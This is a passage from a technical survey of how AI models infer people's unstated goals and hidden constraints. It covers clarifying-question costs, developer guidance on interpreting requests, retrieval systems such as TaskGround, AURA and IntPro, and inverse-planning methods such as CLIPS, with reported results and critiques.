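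Judge models make errors, and training can amplify them because the model learns whatever the judge rewards. In IAP, Qwen2.5-32B provided the reward and also graded the final test, so a style that it overrates would raise both the reward and the test score. M R and colleagues used one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, to split up the descriptions, write the requests, simulate the user and judge the results. Their study with real people is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on any of these steps.

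A faulty judge could also train a model to over-activate, or obey constraints that aren't there. A model rewarded with the grades GPT-5.4 gave under Li and colleagues' shared notes would learn to do this.

When Luo and colleagues replaced their embedding comparison with a judge model, the share of questions that matched a hidden intention fell from 36.4% to 3.6%. They infer that embeddings give a more stable reward, but the result comes from one judge in one set-up, so it doesn't rule out judges in general. Embeddings also have a weakness, since they measure whether a question is on the right topic and not whether its answer would change anything.

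Another problem is that every example in these training sets has something missing, which better judges and simulated users wouldn't fix. M R and colleagues removed at least one detail from every request, and Luo and colleagues stripped the constraints from every training task. A model trained this way never sees a complete request, so it has no chance to learn to take one as written.

### When a question is worth its cost

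Whether a model should ask the user what they meant depends on how likely its best guess is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how much the question would burden the user. Sikes and Sreedharan give the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects the payment to go on a credit card at the end of the month, but the chatbot immediately takes the money from their checking account, which leads to overdraft fees.

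Suppose the chatbot is 90% sure that the customer wants to pay immediately, a mistake costs $35, and answering a question takes about $1 worth of the customer's time. The average cost of guessing is

(1 − 0.9) × $35 = $3.50

so the chatbot should ask. If the customer could easily cancel the payment and a mistake cost only $5, guessing would cost $0.50 on average, and the question wouldn't be worth asking. In general, if a mistake costs *L* and a question costs *c*, guessing is better when the probability of being right is above 1 − *c*/*L*. In this example, that threshold is about 97% for the expensive mistake and 80% for the cheap one.

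This calculation assumes that the answer eliminates the risk of a mistake. If it only reduced the risk from 10% to 4%, the question would be worth (0.10 − 0.04) × $35 = $2.10. That is still more than it costs, but a second question could then save at most another $1.40.

M R and colleagues express the value of a question *a* in a more general form:

*V*(*a* | *h*) = E<sub>o</sub>[max<sub>y</sub> E(*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*)] − max<sub>y</sub> E(*U*(*y*) | *h*)

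Here *h* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's answer, *y* is what the assistant produces, and *U* is how much *y* is worth to the user. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect once it has the answer, averaged over possible answers, and the second is the best it can expect now. For the rent payment, the difference is $3.50 if the answer fully reveals what the user wants. For the car wash, it is close to zero because the stated errand already requires the car.

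The formula leaves out the burden of asking. An ideal reasoner can always ignore an unhelpful answer, so *V* is never negative, and a reward based on *V* alone would never favour stopping. The researchers dealt with this by limiting the number of questions. Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each question. With a penalty of 0.05, for example, a question would increase the reward only if it recovered more than 5% of the missing details on average. The right penalty would depend on the product, because people will presumably answer more questions before a half-hour research task than before a quick reply.

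An assistant can also limit the damage from a mistake by delaying an action, but only if the delay is harmless. The chatbot could schedule the rent for its due date and tell the customer, who would then have time to change the payment method.

To use any of these rules, a model needs a reasonable estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and it has to act on that estimate, which GPT-5.1 failed to do in Bila and colleagues' block-stacking game.

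### How much guessing developers want

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the October 2026 version, OpenAI argues that models must understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer.

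The Spec also limits how far a model should infer intentions. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will later think as a decision the user has already made. As Mowshowitz summarises the new text, a model should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can, check with the person when they might not endorse the request on reflection, and ask for clarification as needed.

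Anthropic gives similar advice in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should also consider the deeper goal behind a request and the standards a person wouldn't think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language already in use. If it notices other bugs while fixing the one the user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. It should ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous.

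Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as rules of action and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. But the two companies agree on most of the practical advice about unstated goals. Neither document gives a model a way to choose between acting on an uncertain guess and asking a question that might annoy the user. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

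The objection to guessing is stronger for some inferences than for others. A model that recommends driving to the car wash is serving the goal the person stated. But if it decides that someone who asks about quitting their job wants reassurance, it is choosing a goal for them, and they may not notice a wrong choice because the answer will still seem sensible. The danger is greater when the model acts on its guess, because it may overstep limits that nobody thought to state.

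A literal reading is also a guess about what someone wants, and it can be wrong, as it was when the bank's chatbot did exactly what the customer said. It is safer for the model to state its assumption, as in "I'll pay this from your checking account today", and give the user time to correct it before acting. IAP already has the model write down the intentions it is assuming, so an assistant could show the user the most important one. This would add only one sentence for the user to read.

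## Retrieving world knowledge, surroundings and past behaviour

A bank's chatbot that isn't sure which account to use for the rent can ask, but it could also check how the customer paid last month. A lookup like this takes no effort from the customer. In retrieval, a system searches something outside the model's weights and adds what it finds to the prompt. Four kinds of information can help with an unstated goal or a hidden constraint:

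| What the system looks up | Query | Example of a result | How it can change the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts about everyday life | Words or concepts in the request | A car wash cleans cars that people bring to it | States a hidden constraint openly |
| Usual requirements of a task | A goal the system has already inferred | A drink needs a clean cup | Adds conditions the person didn't mention |
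| Present surroundings | An object, place or person | The cup is dirty | Shows whether a condition already holds |
| The person's history | What they just did, or a guess at why | They usually highlight a term to get its definition | Makes one of several goals more likely |

Retrieval is meant to help a model infer the goal, but the best search query often depends on that goal. Someone who realises that the car has to be at the car wash can look up where the car is, but they have already made the difficult inference. Searching with the words of the question doesn't require that inference, but it may only return facts about walking short distances. Retrieval also does little for a model that already has the relevant fact but fails to use it, since the model may fail to use a second copy in the prompt too.

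### General facts about everyday life

ConceptNet is a collection of commonsense facts that links more than 8 million entities through 34 kinds of relation. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses it for question answering. A typical system of this kind matches the concepts in a question to entries in the collection, follows the links between them and adds the facts it finds to the prompt as sentences. ATOMIC, in which crowdworkers recorded what people need to do before common actions, could serve the same purpose.

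For the car-wash question, the matching concepts would be the car, the car wash, walking and driving. The collection may well link car washes to cleaning cars, but it may also link walking to exercise and driving to petrol. Identifying which of these facts matters requires thinking about the errand first. *Reasoning in Action* (2026) criticises earlier retrieval methods for conversational agents on similar grounds. It argues that such agents need reasoning ability as well as commonsense knowledge, and treats choosing what to retrieve as an optimisation problem that accounts for both.

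A model can also write the facts itself. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021), people wrote a few questions paired with useful facts. The model followed these examples to write facts about a new question, and the researchers added those facts to the prompt for the final answer. The method set records on three commonsense benchmarks without any fine-tuning. *TSGP* (2022) used a similar first stage, with the instruction "Generate some knowledge about the concepts in the input" and sample facts such as "Some people raise snakes as pets."

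*Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) gives an example with something like a hidden constraint, the height of an entrance. The question is whether a tank or a car is more likely to get through if the entrance is infinitely wide. Models mostly overlooked the height with ordinary prompts, but took it into account when they first wrote down relevant information. One example doesn't show how often this method helps.

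Generated knowledge suits a model that has a fact but doesn't use it, because the model has to state the fact before answering. It is closer to prompting than to retrieval, but it shares retrieval's problem of choosing a query. A model told to write about "the concepts in the input" could comply by stating that walking 100 metres takes about a minute. STAR has the model state the task instead, which may be why it worked so well for Jo, helping far more than telling the model where the car was. Jo's simulated documents, which explained that the car needed washing after a road trip, added little to a prompt that already worked almost every time. Because Jo wrote them, the experiment couldn't show whether a real search would have found anything so relevant.

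Two experiments from 2026 suggest that added knowledge helps newer models least when the goal is implicit or the model can already work out the information. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models received retrieved notes on standard algorithms for problems about networks, such as finding the shortest route. The notes helped when a task was close to a standard problem and described it explicitly. When the models had to infer the problem from indirect wording, they used the notes less reliably, and in some settings the notes lowered performance. The researchers suggest that a model may copy the standard algorithm without adapting it to the task. These are programming problems, but a model might make a similar mistake with errands by retrieving general advice about short trips and applying it to a trip that needs the car.

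The other experiment, reported in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan, 2026), gave models a graph of each sentence's meaning, which shows, for instance, who did what to whom. Earlier researchers had reported large gains from such graphs. But when Nguyen and colleagues chose the training settings in the same way for every model, models given only the text did as well as those given graphs, or better. The graphs also didn't improve the models' grasp of the relations in a sentence. The experiment involved no retrieval of world knowledge, so it bears only indirectly on ConceptNet, but it is a good reason not to assume that gains from added knowledge in 2021 carry over to models that have learned far more from their training data.

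### Deriving "drive" from axioms

A fact in a prompt has only as much influence as the model gives it. A program that applies formal rules, by contrast, must respect every rule it has. Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, uses the car-wash question to argue for such a system. It stores facts as triples, like those in ATOMIC, together with axioms about what the relations mean. The program starts from the goal and works backwards to what would have to be true, a procedure called backward chaining:

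1. The goal is that something washes the car: washes(*x*, car).
2. One axiom restricts what can do the washing. If washes(*x*, *y*), then *x* is a car wash. So *x* must be a car wash.
3. Another axiom makes washing a special case of being in the same place. If washes(*x*, *y*), then sharesLocation(*x*, *y*). So the car must be where the car wash is.
4. The car is currently with its owner and not at the car wash. Any successful plan therefore has to move the car, which means driving.

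The distance doesn't appear in any of these steps, so it can't affect the answer. The same is true when the system works with probabilities. Soru's basic rule is that if *A* implies *B*, then

P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*)

The car must be at the car wash to be washed there, so the probability of a successful wash can't exceed the probability that the car is there. If the owner walks, both probabilities are practically zero. In Li and colleagues' distance sweep, however, the errand acted as just another factor added to distance in the models' decisions.

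The derivation would also give the right answer to the other half of a paired test, in which the owner wants a gift card. That goal doesn't include washing the car, so neither axiom applies. Nothing requires the car to move, and the owner can walk.

These axioms are too strict for everyday life, though. A person who washes a car in the driveway would count as a car wash under the rule in step 2, and a mobile car-washing service would break the chain in step 4 because it can come to the car. Someone would have to write these exceptions, as well as axioms for every other kind of errand, such as going to a pharmacy or a copy shop. A language model would probably also have to translate the request into the goal in step 1, and might get it wrong. Soru proposes using small language models to extract the knowledge from text on the web, but that text often leaves such requirements out.

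Soru presents the system as a vision and reports no experiments, but the derivation shows that a few explicit rules are enough to answer the question. It is still unclear whether a system could find the right rules for a question its designers hadn't seen.

### What a household task requires

The requirements of common household tasks are easier to list in advance. In *TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a person tells a household robot that they have a few minutes for lunch between calls. They plan to make a sandwich at the kitchen counter and "sip some water at the dining table", and want the area ready. The robot should clean the counter and the table, and also wash the cup, which the person never mentions.

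TaskGround, published in May 2026, handles such a request in four steps:

- A language model reads the request and a short inventory of the rooms, objects and their states, and selects whatever might be relevant. The prompt tells it to include tools that nobody has named, such as a cloth for wiping a table.
- The model receives details of the selected objects and lists the goals in order, such as a clean table and a cup on it.
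- A program adds missing goals using fixed rules. For example, serving water requires a clean cup, and a dishwasher must be closed before it starts.
- Another program turns the goals into commands for the robot and adds routine steps, such as opening a freezer before taking something out.

The fixed rules make forming a query much easier because the system consults them after it has inferred some of the goals. It can look up what drinking water requires without already knowing that the cup matters. But the rule can't help if the model doesn't infer that the person needs water, or if it leaves the cup out of its selection.

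When the researchers gave models the whole scene and asked for commands directly, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 missed the cup, while GPT-5 washed it. They then tested TaskGround on 400 household tasks in two simulated environments. On the 200 tasks in the first environment that had no required order of steps, GPT-5's success rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. For Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, it rose from zero to 47.5%. The table shows what share of the relevant objects each method found on these tasks, and what share of the unstated goal conditions it recovered:

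| Method | GPT-5: objects | GPT-5: conditions | Qwen3.5-9B: objects | Qwen3.5-9B: conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene, direct commands | 80.8% | 77.9% | 37.4% | 18.0% |
| Selected objects, direct commands | 96.0% | 81.8% | 86.5% | 43.8% |
| TaskGround | 96.0% | 91.2% | 85.6% | 79.3% |

Finding the right objects helped GPT-5 only a little. Qwen3.5-9B gained more, but it still recovered fewer than half the conditions until it could list goals and leave the commands to a program. The last row therefore reflects both better inference and better execution. Some failures were unrelated to unstated goals. For instance, GPT-4.1 correctly inferred that it should fetch bread but tried to take it out of a closed freezer. In the paper's ablation, the fixed rules improve success rates but account for only part of the gain.

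The rules also match the test closely. The tasks that require steps in a certain order come from routines such as cleaning a surface before placing things on it and closing an appliance before starting it, and TaskGround's rules include both. Li, Feng and colleagues wrote the rules before the evaluation and kept the hidden goals out of them, but the rules would probably help less in a household with different routines.

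The test doesn't measure over-activation either. A task counts as a success if all the required conditions hold at the end, so washing every cup in the kitchen wouldn't count against the system unless it interfered with one of them. A person who planned to drink from a bottle might find the extra washing annoying. Pairing the lunch request with one that mentions a bottle would show whether the system leaves out the cup when nobody needs it.

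### What is around the user now

TaskGround receives the complete state of the house, including the dirty cup. An assistant often sees much less and has to decide what to check. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" The person may want to know whether Lin Wei, who runs a café, is free to talk. The assistant can see where she is, but it has to use a tool to find out whether she is busy.

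AURA, published in June 2026, infers a possible need before using any tools. A language model states the literal request, lists what else the person may want to know, recommends tools and gives a gap score between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that the literal answer is enough, and 1 means that the person really wants something else. The score sets a limit on the number of lookups:

| Gap score | Maximum lookups |
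|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.8 and above | 5 |

The system can stop before it uses all the lookups that the gap score permits. In the Lin Wei example, a score of 0.6 permits three, but the system stops after two because it has found that she is busy. It then gives her location and warns that this is a bad time.

The researchers tested AURA on 100 questions in a simulated town, using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Another copy of GPT-4o mini judged how well each answer covered the unstated need, on a scale from 0 to 1. AURA averaged 0.804. A version without intent inference, which could use the same tools up to three times, averaged 0.733, and one that could see only the public scene averaged 0.223. Most of the benefit therefore came from access to the hidden information. Inferring the need first added 0.071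 overall, and it added 0.29 on questions like the one about Lin Wei, where the wording gives no hint of the need. AURA did slightly worse than the version without intent inference when the question was about someone's unspoken plans.

Li, Liu and colleagues then tested the limit and the recommended tools separately:

| Version | Coverage of unstated need | Lookups per question |
|---|---|---|
| No intent inference | 0.733 | 1.11 |
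| Limit only | 0.827 | 1.20 |
| Recommended tools only | 0.813 | 1.74 |
| Both (AURA) | 0.804 | 1.75 |

The limit alone did better than the full system, with fewer lookups. The researchers conclude that the gap score is what matters and suggest dropping the recommendations. But the version with only the limit also tries tools in a fixed order that reliably reaches the one revealing a person's private state, which may explain some of its advantage. In a pilot with 25 questions, a version that always checked private information scored 0.851, compared with AURA's 0.803. This difference could be chance, but it suggests that much of the skill needed for this test is knowing where to look.

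Every question in the test has an unstated need behind it, so a system would not lose points for reporting Lin Wei's mood to everyone who asked where she was. A paired version of the test would also include people who ask only because they need to know where to deliver a parcel.

The gap score is also a poor guide to how much a lookup will help. When the score was between 0.4 and 0.5, AURA beat the version without intent inference by 0.167 on average. When it was between 0.7 and 0.8, AURA did worse by 0.045, though that difference could be chance. The wording of questions with high gap scores often already prompted the simpler version to check the right thing. The score works for triggering a lookup, but it doesn't estimate how valuable the information will be, which an assistant would need to know to judge whether the lookup is worthwhile.

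Guessing a need before searching can also make the search too narrow when the question could concern anyone. One user asked whether anyone was setting up something for the next day, and a resident was privately planning to invite another on a hike. AURA used all its lookups on one person and missed the plan, while the simpler system began by listing everyone and found it.

Human raters found no clear advantage in helpfulness or other qualities for AURA's answers over those of the version without intent inference, and they rated AURA significantly lower on factual accuracy. Its answers were nearly twice as long, and the researchers acknowledge that more of what it says lacks support from its lookups. The judge model's scores couldn't reveal this problem because they measured only whether an answer covered the unstated need. A simple remedy would be to let AURA mention only needs it has checked.

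### What the person has done before

A reader who highlights a technical term may want a definition, a comparison with similar terms or the idea's origin. The article alone may not be enough to tell which, but the reader's earlier highlights could help. In *IntPro*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide when to search a person's history and what to search for.

IntPro searches for past records with a similar purpose, because searching with the highlighted text tends to find records on the same topic, and the reader may have had a different purpose each time. It represents each past action by an intent explanation, which contains a quotation of the action, its likely goal and the clue that connects the two. An explanation might be that the reader highlighted "kill chain" to get a definition, because the article uses the term without explaining it. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B,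 is given the correct intention for each past record and writes the explanation.

The intention behind a new action is unknown, so IntPro writes one or more candidate explanations in the same form and uses each as a query. This resembles an earlier method in which a model writes a hypothetical document that would answer a question, then searches for real documents like it. Each query is still a guess, but using several can cover more than one possible goal.

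Each candidate retrieves a list of the most similar records. The system then ranks every record *d* by two numbers, in this order:

- *f*(*d*), the number of lists that include the record
- *s̄*(*d*), its average similarity to the candidates that retrieved it

A record that appears in two lists, with similarities of 0.70 and 0.74, ranks higher than a record that appears in only one, with a similarity of 0.90. This favours records that fit several guesses, which is sensible if the guesses are different. But if two of them are the same wrong guess in different words, they can push the right record down the ranking.

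Liu and colleagues compared kinds of query using Gemini 3 Flash. On lines of scripted dialogue, the model predicted the correct intention 55.6% of the time when it searched with an intent explanation, 55.1% when it searched with the line itself and 49.7% with no search. On social media posts from Weibo, the corresponding figures were 64.0%, 59.7% and 47.1%. History clearly helped on the posts, and searching with an intent explanation helped somewhat more than searching with the post itself. On the dialogue, the choice between these two queries made almost no difference. In another table in the paper, Gemini 3 Flash scores only 41.4% on the dialogue with no search, so changes in the set-up can matter more than the choice of query. Because the tests used only one query per case, they provide no evidence for the ranking rule.

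Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples that answer directly and from others that search first. In reinforcement learning, it makes eight attempts at each case and receives rewards for a valid format, for the correct intention and for its decision about searching. The last reward depends on α, the share of the eight attempts that were correct:

| | Correct intention | Wrong intention |
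|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | α | −(1 − α) |
| Searched first | 1 − α | −α |

If six of the eight attempts are correct, α is 0.75. A correct direct answer then earns 0.75 and a correct answer after a search earns only 0.25, so the model learns not to search in easy cases. When the rewards for accuracy and for the decision are combined, searching has the higher expected reward if

*p*<sub>search</sub> − *p*<sub>direct</sub> > α − 0.5

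where each *p* is the probability of being right by that route. At α = 0.75, searching has to improve accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. In hard cases, the rule can favour searching even when it makes the answer worse. If the model is right 30% of the time without a search and 10% with one, and α is 0.2, searching still has the higher reward. The researchers describe this as a bounded preference for retrieval on contexts that the model rarely solves. It encourages exploration, but it could also teach a model to rely on a history that misleads it.

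The table gives results for Qwen3-4B after both stages. The reading data come from 23 people who highlighted passages in 19 articles. The first three rows use the same trained model, with the search forced off, forced on or left to the model:

| | Reading | Dialogue | Weibo posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 48.71% | 67.32% | 75.51% |
| Always searches | 45.36% | 66.85% | 77.16% |
| Decides each time | 51.45% | 69.70% | 79.63% |
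| Share of cases in which it chose to search | 12.02% | 19.82% | 45.06% |
| Accuracy with a perfect choice each time | 57.53% | 76.49% | 85.60% |

Always searching lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets, which is good evidence that more history isn't always better. Choosing when to search beat never searching by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. It also beat searching just as often but at random, by 2.5 to 3.4 points, so the model had learned something about which cases to search.

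The reward for the decision improved accuracy on all three datasets with each of three models, by 1.7 to 6.6 points over the same training without it. These results don't show how well a model would do with the same reinforcement learning if it never had access to the history. Forcing IntPro not to search doesn't quite test this, because the model learned to rely on searching in some cases.

The history helps only if the current action has a similar purpose. Four earlier remarks labelled as praise helped the model recognise "You are really good" as sincere. But when a Weibo user posted their own recording, two earlier posts about other people's music led the model to infer the wrong intention. The right answers also came from fixed lists of seven to 30 intentions, whereas an assistant that has to work out why someone is looking in a coin purse has no such list.

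### Irrelevant results, stale habits and privacy

Search software can fail in simpler ways too. While testing InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product, Jo found that it had matched "should i walk or drive" to "tell me about yourself" with a similarity of 0.95. Both phrases have 22 characters, and a bug made the program treat phrases of equal length as nearly identical. The product also replaced the language model's answer with a stored one if the similarity exceeded 0.70. Jo fixed the comparison and raised the threshold to 0.85. Raising the threshold alone would not have blocked this match, because it scored 0.95. After both fixes, the question reached the language model, which recommended walking.

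A correct match can also be out of date. Someone who highlights terms for their definitions while learning a subject may want comparisons a year later. IntPro's ranking doesn't factor in when a record was made, so a long-standing habit with many records can outweigh a recent change. Liu and colleagues used fixed histories and acknowledge that they didn't test changing ones. AURA's general memory weights recency at 0.3, importance at 0.4 and similarity in wording at 0.3. Including recency should reduce the influence of outdated habits, but it could also hide a useful habit that comes up only once a year, such as how someone files their taxes.

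Facts about the present can become outdated even faster. Soru imagines a home camera system that detects a person with a box at the gate at 22:04 and must decide whether they are delivering a parcel or planning a burglary. The system would look up whether the household expects a delivery, how late the courier company works and how common burglaries are in the area. If the household cancels its order, only one of these entries has to change. This is an advantage over storing the knowledge in a model's weights only if somebody updates the entry.

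In AURA's simulated town, people's beliefs can also be out of date, because they learn where others are only by meeting them. If a user asks whether Lin Wei thinks a neighbour is at home, the system should report what she believes, even if the neighbour has left. An assistant that looks up only the current facts would misunderstand someone who is acting on old information.

All of these records can reveal a lot about a person. A full description of a house shows routines and possessions, which is one reason Li, Feng and colleagues favour small models that can run locally. With TaskGround, Qwen3.5-9B scored 47.5% on the 200 tasks, about the same as GPT-5 when given the whole scene without TaskGround (45.5%). But GPT-5 with TaskGround scored 73.5%, so keeping the data at home means considerably worse performance. A local model could select the relevant objects and send only those to a larger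 model. The larger model would then receive much less information about the house, but that information would be closely related to what the person was doing.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested privacy with 30 questions answerable from public facts, and banned certain tools for each. AURA never used a banned tool. A standard agent that chose its tools as it went used one in about a quarter of cases, and an agent that planned all its lookups in advance used one in 79%. The three were about equally accurate. This is a clear advantage for AURA, but the questions were literal, and its gap score allows few or no lookups for literal questions. In the main test, AURA earned its score by revealing whether people were busy, lonely or stressed to a user who had only asked where they were. Those people were simulated, but real people might object to having this information revealed.

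IntPro keeps each person's history separate and searches only the current user's. However, it is designed to pass the inferred intention and an explanation to another language model, which does the task. The explanation can reflect patterns from the history, so a company running the second model could learn about the user's past habits without seeing the records. Passing on only the intention would reveal less, but the second model could not check whether the inference made sense.

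## Working backwards from actions to goals

A record showing that someone usually slices their fruit doesn't settle what they are doing with it today. An assistant has to weigh the habit against the person's present behaviour, and inverse planning provides a formula for this:

P(goal | actions, context) ∝ P(actions | goal, context) × P(goal | context)

The last term is the prior, or how likely the goal was before the person acted. The term before it is the likelihood, or how probable the person's actions would be if they had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A program multiplies the two terms for every goal it is considering, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results, called posterior probabilities, add up to 1.

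### Fruit on the counter

Suppose someone puts fruit on the kitchen counter and may want to slice it, wash it or throw it away. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same in a real system:

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of putting fruit on the counter | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Wash | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Discard | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

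Slicing and washing start out equally likely, but most people who want to wash fruit take it straight to the sink. The priors also depend on context. If the fruit is mouldy, they might be 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, and the same action would give posteriors of 0.26, 0.07 and 0.67.

Now suppose the fruit is fresh, the assistant is next to a knife and a colander, and the person says, "Pass me that." Someone who wants to slice the fruit needs a knife, so the probability of this request might be 0.5. For the other two goals it might be 0.1, since the person can manage without help. Multiplying the earlier products by these probabilities gives 0.14, 0.008 and 0.002, which normalize to posteriors of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.01.

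To choose an object, the assistant adds up the probability of the knife under each goal. If a person who is slicing means the knife 95% of the time, a person who is washing means it 5% of the time, and a person who is discarding could mean either, the total is

0.93 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.90

The words "pass me that" make slicing a more likely goal, and slicing requires a knife, even though the words don't describe one. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the action and the words are independent once the goal is known. It also divides all the probability among three goals, so any other goal, such as arranging a still life, gets none.

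### What a language model can contribute

Programmers used to write the list of goals, the priors and the rules for computing likelihoods by hand, which limited inverse planning to small artificial worlds. A language model can help with all three.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes GOOD, a method in which a model proposes goals in ordinary language and adds or drops them as a conversation continues. The model also simulates a user with each goal to estimate how likely the user's words would be. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the likelihood of actions in a similar way. To help a robot infer what a person is trying to build, the model predicts what the person would do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with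 what the person did.

With this division of labour, the model only has to judge how someone with a known goal would behave, which is easier than working out what a person wants. A program then infers the goal from those judgements. Errors in the judgements still carry through to the answer, and the program cannot infer a goal that is missing from the list of candidates.

### Why the speaker chose those words

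Some of the information in a request comes from what the speaker could have said instead. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a room with books everywhere and only one coat, which is on the sofa. Someone who could use either a book or the coat says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" They probably want the book, because they could have asked for the coat by name.

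Rational speech act theory expresses this reasoning as a calculation. It assumes that speakers choose words that would lead a literal-minded listener to the right object, and that real listeners work backwards from that choice. In a simple version, which leaves out the effort of saying longer phrases,

*S*(words | object) ∝ *L*<sub>0</sub>(object | words)<sup>α</sup>

*L*(object | words) ∝ *S*(words | object) × P(object)

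*L*<sub>0</sub> is the literal listener, who divides the probability equally among the objects that fit the words. *S* is the speaker, *L* is the real listener, and α measures how carefully the speaker chooses words.

Suppose there is one book on the sofa and two elsewhere, and the speaker can say "the coat", "the book" or "that from the sofa". The literal listener would find the coat with certainty from "the coat" and half the time from "that from the sofa". With α = 1, a speaker who wants the coat therefore mentions the sofa a third of the time. For a speaker who wants the book on the sofa, "the book" would succeed only a third of the time and "that from the sofa" half the time, so this speaker mentions the sofa 60% of the time. If both objects were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the book is

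0.60 / (0.60 + 0.33) ≈ 0.64

With a more careful speaker (α = 4), it rises to 0.93. This is inverse planning with words as the actions, and it makes Grice's account of conversation quantitative.

### CLIPS

CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) combines evidence from actions and words. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, tested it in a puzzle where a person wants one of four coloured gems. The gems are often behind locked doors, each of which needs a key of its own colour. If the person says "Can you pass me the red key?" and there are three, CLIPS works out which one they mean:

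1. For each gem, a planning program works out how the person and the assistant could reach it together.
2. The program estimates how likely the person's actions are under each plan. Actions that make the plan cheaper are more likely.
3. It selects a few important steps from the plan, such as handing over a particular key. A language model then estimates how likely someone would be to express those steps in the words the person used.
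4. CLIPS multiplies the probability of each gem by both likelihoods and rescales the results to add up to 1.
5. The assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the gems according to their probabilities.

The rule in step 2 is

P(*a*) ∝ *e*<sup>−β*Q*(*a*)</sup>

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected cost of reaching the gem after action *a*, and β is how reliably the person chooses cheap actions. If one action costs two units more than another, it is about 7.4 times less likely with β = 1, but only 1.2 times less likely with β = 0.1. CLIPS allows for several values of β because it doesn't know how good a planner the person is.

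When CLIPS updates its estimate, it ignores the likelihood of the assistant's own actions. Otherwise, an assistant that had been standing still might treat its own inaction as evidence that the person's goal required no help.

Because of step 5, the assistant doesn't have to be certain of the goal. In one problem, the person asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS opens the one that gives access to both the blue and the green gem. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, so CLIPS fetches both. Here CLIPS supplies a requirement the person left out, much as a good answer to the car-wash question would, but it can do so only because the planner contains the rules about doors and keys.

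Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe CLIPS as an application of rational speech act theory to joint plans. But its model of the speaker is simpler than the theory's, because the speaker mentions a random selection of important steps without considering whether a listener would understand. CLIPS can identify the right red key because only one red key is useful, but in the sofa example it would depend on the language model assigning a low probability to "that from the sofa" as a way to ask for a coat.

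The researchers wrote 30 problems for the puzzle and compared CLIPS with versions that used only words or only actions. They also tested a program that carried out the literal instruction as efficiently as possible, GPT-4V (an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images), and 100 people:

| | Probability given to the right gem | Precision in choosing how to help | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
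| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal instruction | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |

Guessing among four gems would give the right one a probability of 0.25, so the actions alone revealed very little, but combining them with the words helped a lot. The same was true in 25 household problems, where CLIPS gave the right goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. In one problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives" without saying how many, but the number of plates indicates how many are needed.

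CLIPS had some advantages in these tests because the researchers designed the problems to need both kinds of evidence, and the simulated person followed a joint plan of the kind CLIPS assumes. The comparison with people is a more independent test. CLIPS's estimates of the goal had a correlation of 0.93 with the participants' average judgements, which suggests that its assumptions about behaviour are reasonable in this puzzle. The main obstacle to everyday use is that CLIPS checks every possible goal and many possible plans, and a kitchen involves far more goals and plans than the puzzle does.

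### Learning to infer the intention first

For their method, FISER, Wan and colleagues trained a model on labelled examples to predict the person's intention directly, instead of testing how well each goal explains the person's behaviour. The model first predicts what the person wants the robot to do, such as handing over a particular book, and then chooses the robot's actions. An optional earlier stage predicts the part of the person's own plan that the request serves, such as putting all the books in a box.

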